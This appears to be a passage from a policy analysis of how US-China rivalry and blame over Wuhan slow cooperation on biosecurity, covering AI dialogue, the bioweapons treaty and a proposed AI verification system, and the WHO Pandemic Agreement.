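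Several things other than blame have slowed the dialogue. In May Bessent predicted that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but in early September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, lamented that there had still been none for more than two years. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, because so many agencies on both sides have overlapping roles. The governments have also wanted different things from talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the earlier round as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risks.

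Rivalry had its greatest effect on what Trump was willing to promise. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That is a fear of losing a race, and he could have it without believing that China has biological weapons.

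Experts at a Brookings event in October had modest hopes for AI dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes James Lewis as saying that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. Lewis, who believes states need a shared sense of threat before they can agree, thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. An incident channel that started this way could cover biology later, once officials had some practice with it.

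### The treaty and its missing inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. Its subjects include compliance and verification, scientific developments, assistance to poorer members and the treaty's tiny budget. Members had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but all of these subjects were still on its agenda at its sixth session that August. NTI held side events on AI and biology during the session. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a package that all the others support.

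That September President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty and would develop an AI verification system that everyone could trust. In the same part of the speech he blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The accusation probably helped to motivate his offer to cooperate, since a leader who thinks foreign laboratories caused a pandemic has a strong reason to want them checked.

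The proposal is so far only a statement of intent, and the speech did not explain how such a system would work. AI could search scientific papers, purchases and satellite images for signs of a hidden weapons programme much faster than human analysts could. But it would have the most data on countries that publish a lot and the least on those that hide their work. It might therefore miss a programme inside a closed military laboratory and repeatedly flag an honest vaccine institute that has published hundreds of papers, so people would still have to inspect laboratories in person. Governments would also have to agree on who trains the system and who sees its results, and China or Russia would be unlikely to accept an American system's findings about their laboratories.

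The treaty lacks inspectors for reasons beyond suspicion of rivals. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol that many of its allies supported. American officials argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The first argument is partly about rivals, because it rests on the assumption that they would cheat, but the second would apply even if every foreign inspector came from a friendly country.

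### The pandemic agreement and the American withdrawal

In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and adopted it the next day. China supported it, while the United States had stopped negotiating in January on Trump's orders.

The agreement would extend the bargain that ended the Indonesian influenza dispute. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. The members left the working details to an annex and asked negotiators to have it ready for the assembly of May 2026. In 2025 the agreement had been adopted but was not yet binding, because no country can sign it until the assembly adopts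 the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it.

The dispute over the annex is mainly between richer and poorer countries. Many developing countries want guaranteed vaccines, and help in making their own, before they promise to share samples. Countries with large drug industries want fast access to samples and fewer fixed obligations on their companies. Even close relations between China and the United States would leave this dispute unresolved.

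Rivalry had more to do with the American withdrawal from the WHO, which Trump ordered on the first day of his second term and which took effect in January 2026. He cited the agency's handling of a pandemic that began in Wuhan, its failure to reform, the influence of other member states, and payments that he considered unfair because China paid far less than the United States despite its much larger population. Much of that list involves blame for China. But Trump also rejected work with friendly countries, and he might well have left the WHO anyway because he dislikes international organisations and wants to cut foreign spending.

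The withdrawal took effect a year after it was ordered. None of the cooperative measures moved as fast, partly because a government can leave an organisation on its own but needs at least one other government to make an agreement.

### Rivalry compared with the other obstacles

The causes of delay differ a good deal from one measure to another.

| Measure | Furthest documented stage | Role of rivalry | Other obstacles |
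| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening | Voluntary checks by large suppliers | Small | Official neglect, weak enforcement, small suppliers |
| Rules against mirror life | Scientists' statements | Very small | Little urgency, since nobody can build it yet |
| Tianjin guidelines | Endorsement by academies | Unclear | Voluntary, with no monitoring |
| US-China AI dialogue | Meetings and an agreed incident channel | Large | Overlapping agencies, different aims |
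| Stronger weapons treaty | Negotiation | Large | Consensus rule, commercial secrets |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted text | Small | Dispute over vaccines and technology |

Rivalry seems to do the most damage where governments would have to reveal what their models or military laboratories can do. This fits the defenders' view that states are being careful about what they give away. Rivalry matters much less for DNA screening, where the American government has failed to act on requests from American companies, senators from both parties and the leading AI developers. Critics of blame would be wrong to attribute that failure to hostility towards China.

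An important weakness of this comparison is that it covers only measures that somebody proposed. If blame makes a subject too embarrassing to raise, negotiations on it never start, and the comparison misses the effect. Laboratory accidents may be such a subject. Accident reports reveal little of military value, so on the defenders' view cooperation on them should have survived. Yet accident reporting is absent from the experts' seven points and from every public account of the AI dialogue. Years of accusations about a laboratory in Wuhan could explain the omission, since any Chinese official who proposed accident reporting would invite questions about that laboratory. The omission could also reflect a habit of hiding bad news, which is much older than the accusations, or the organisers' decision to discuss AI and terrorism.

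Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Mandatory DNA screening would be easy to add to their agenda, because each government could require it at home without waiting for the other. Accident reporting would be a more revealing test of the effects of blame, because if the two governments can discuss it while they still disagree about Wuhan, blame has hindered cooperation less than its critics fear.
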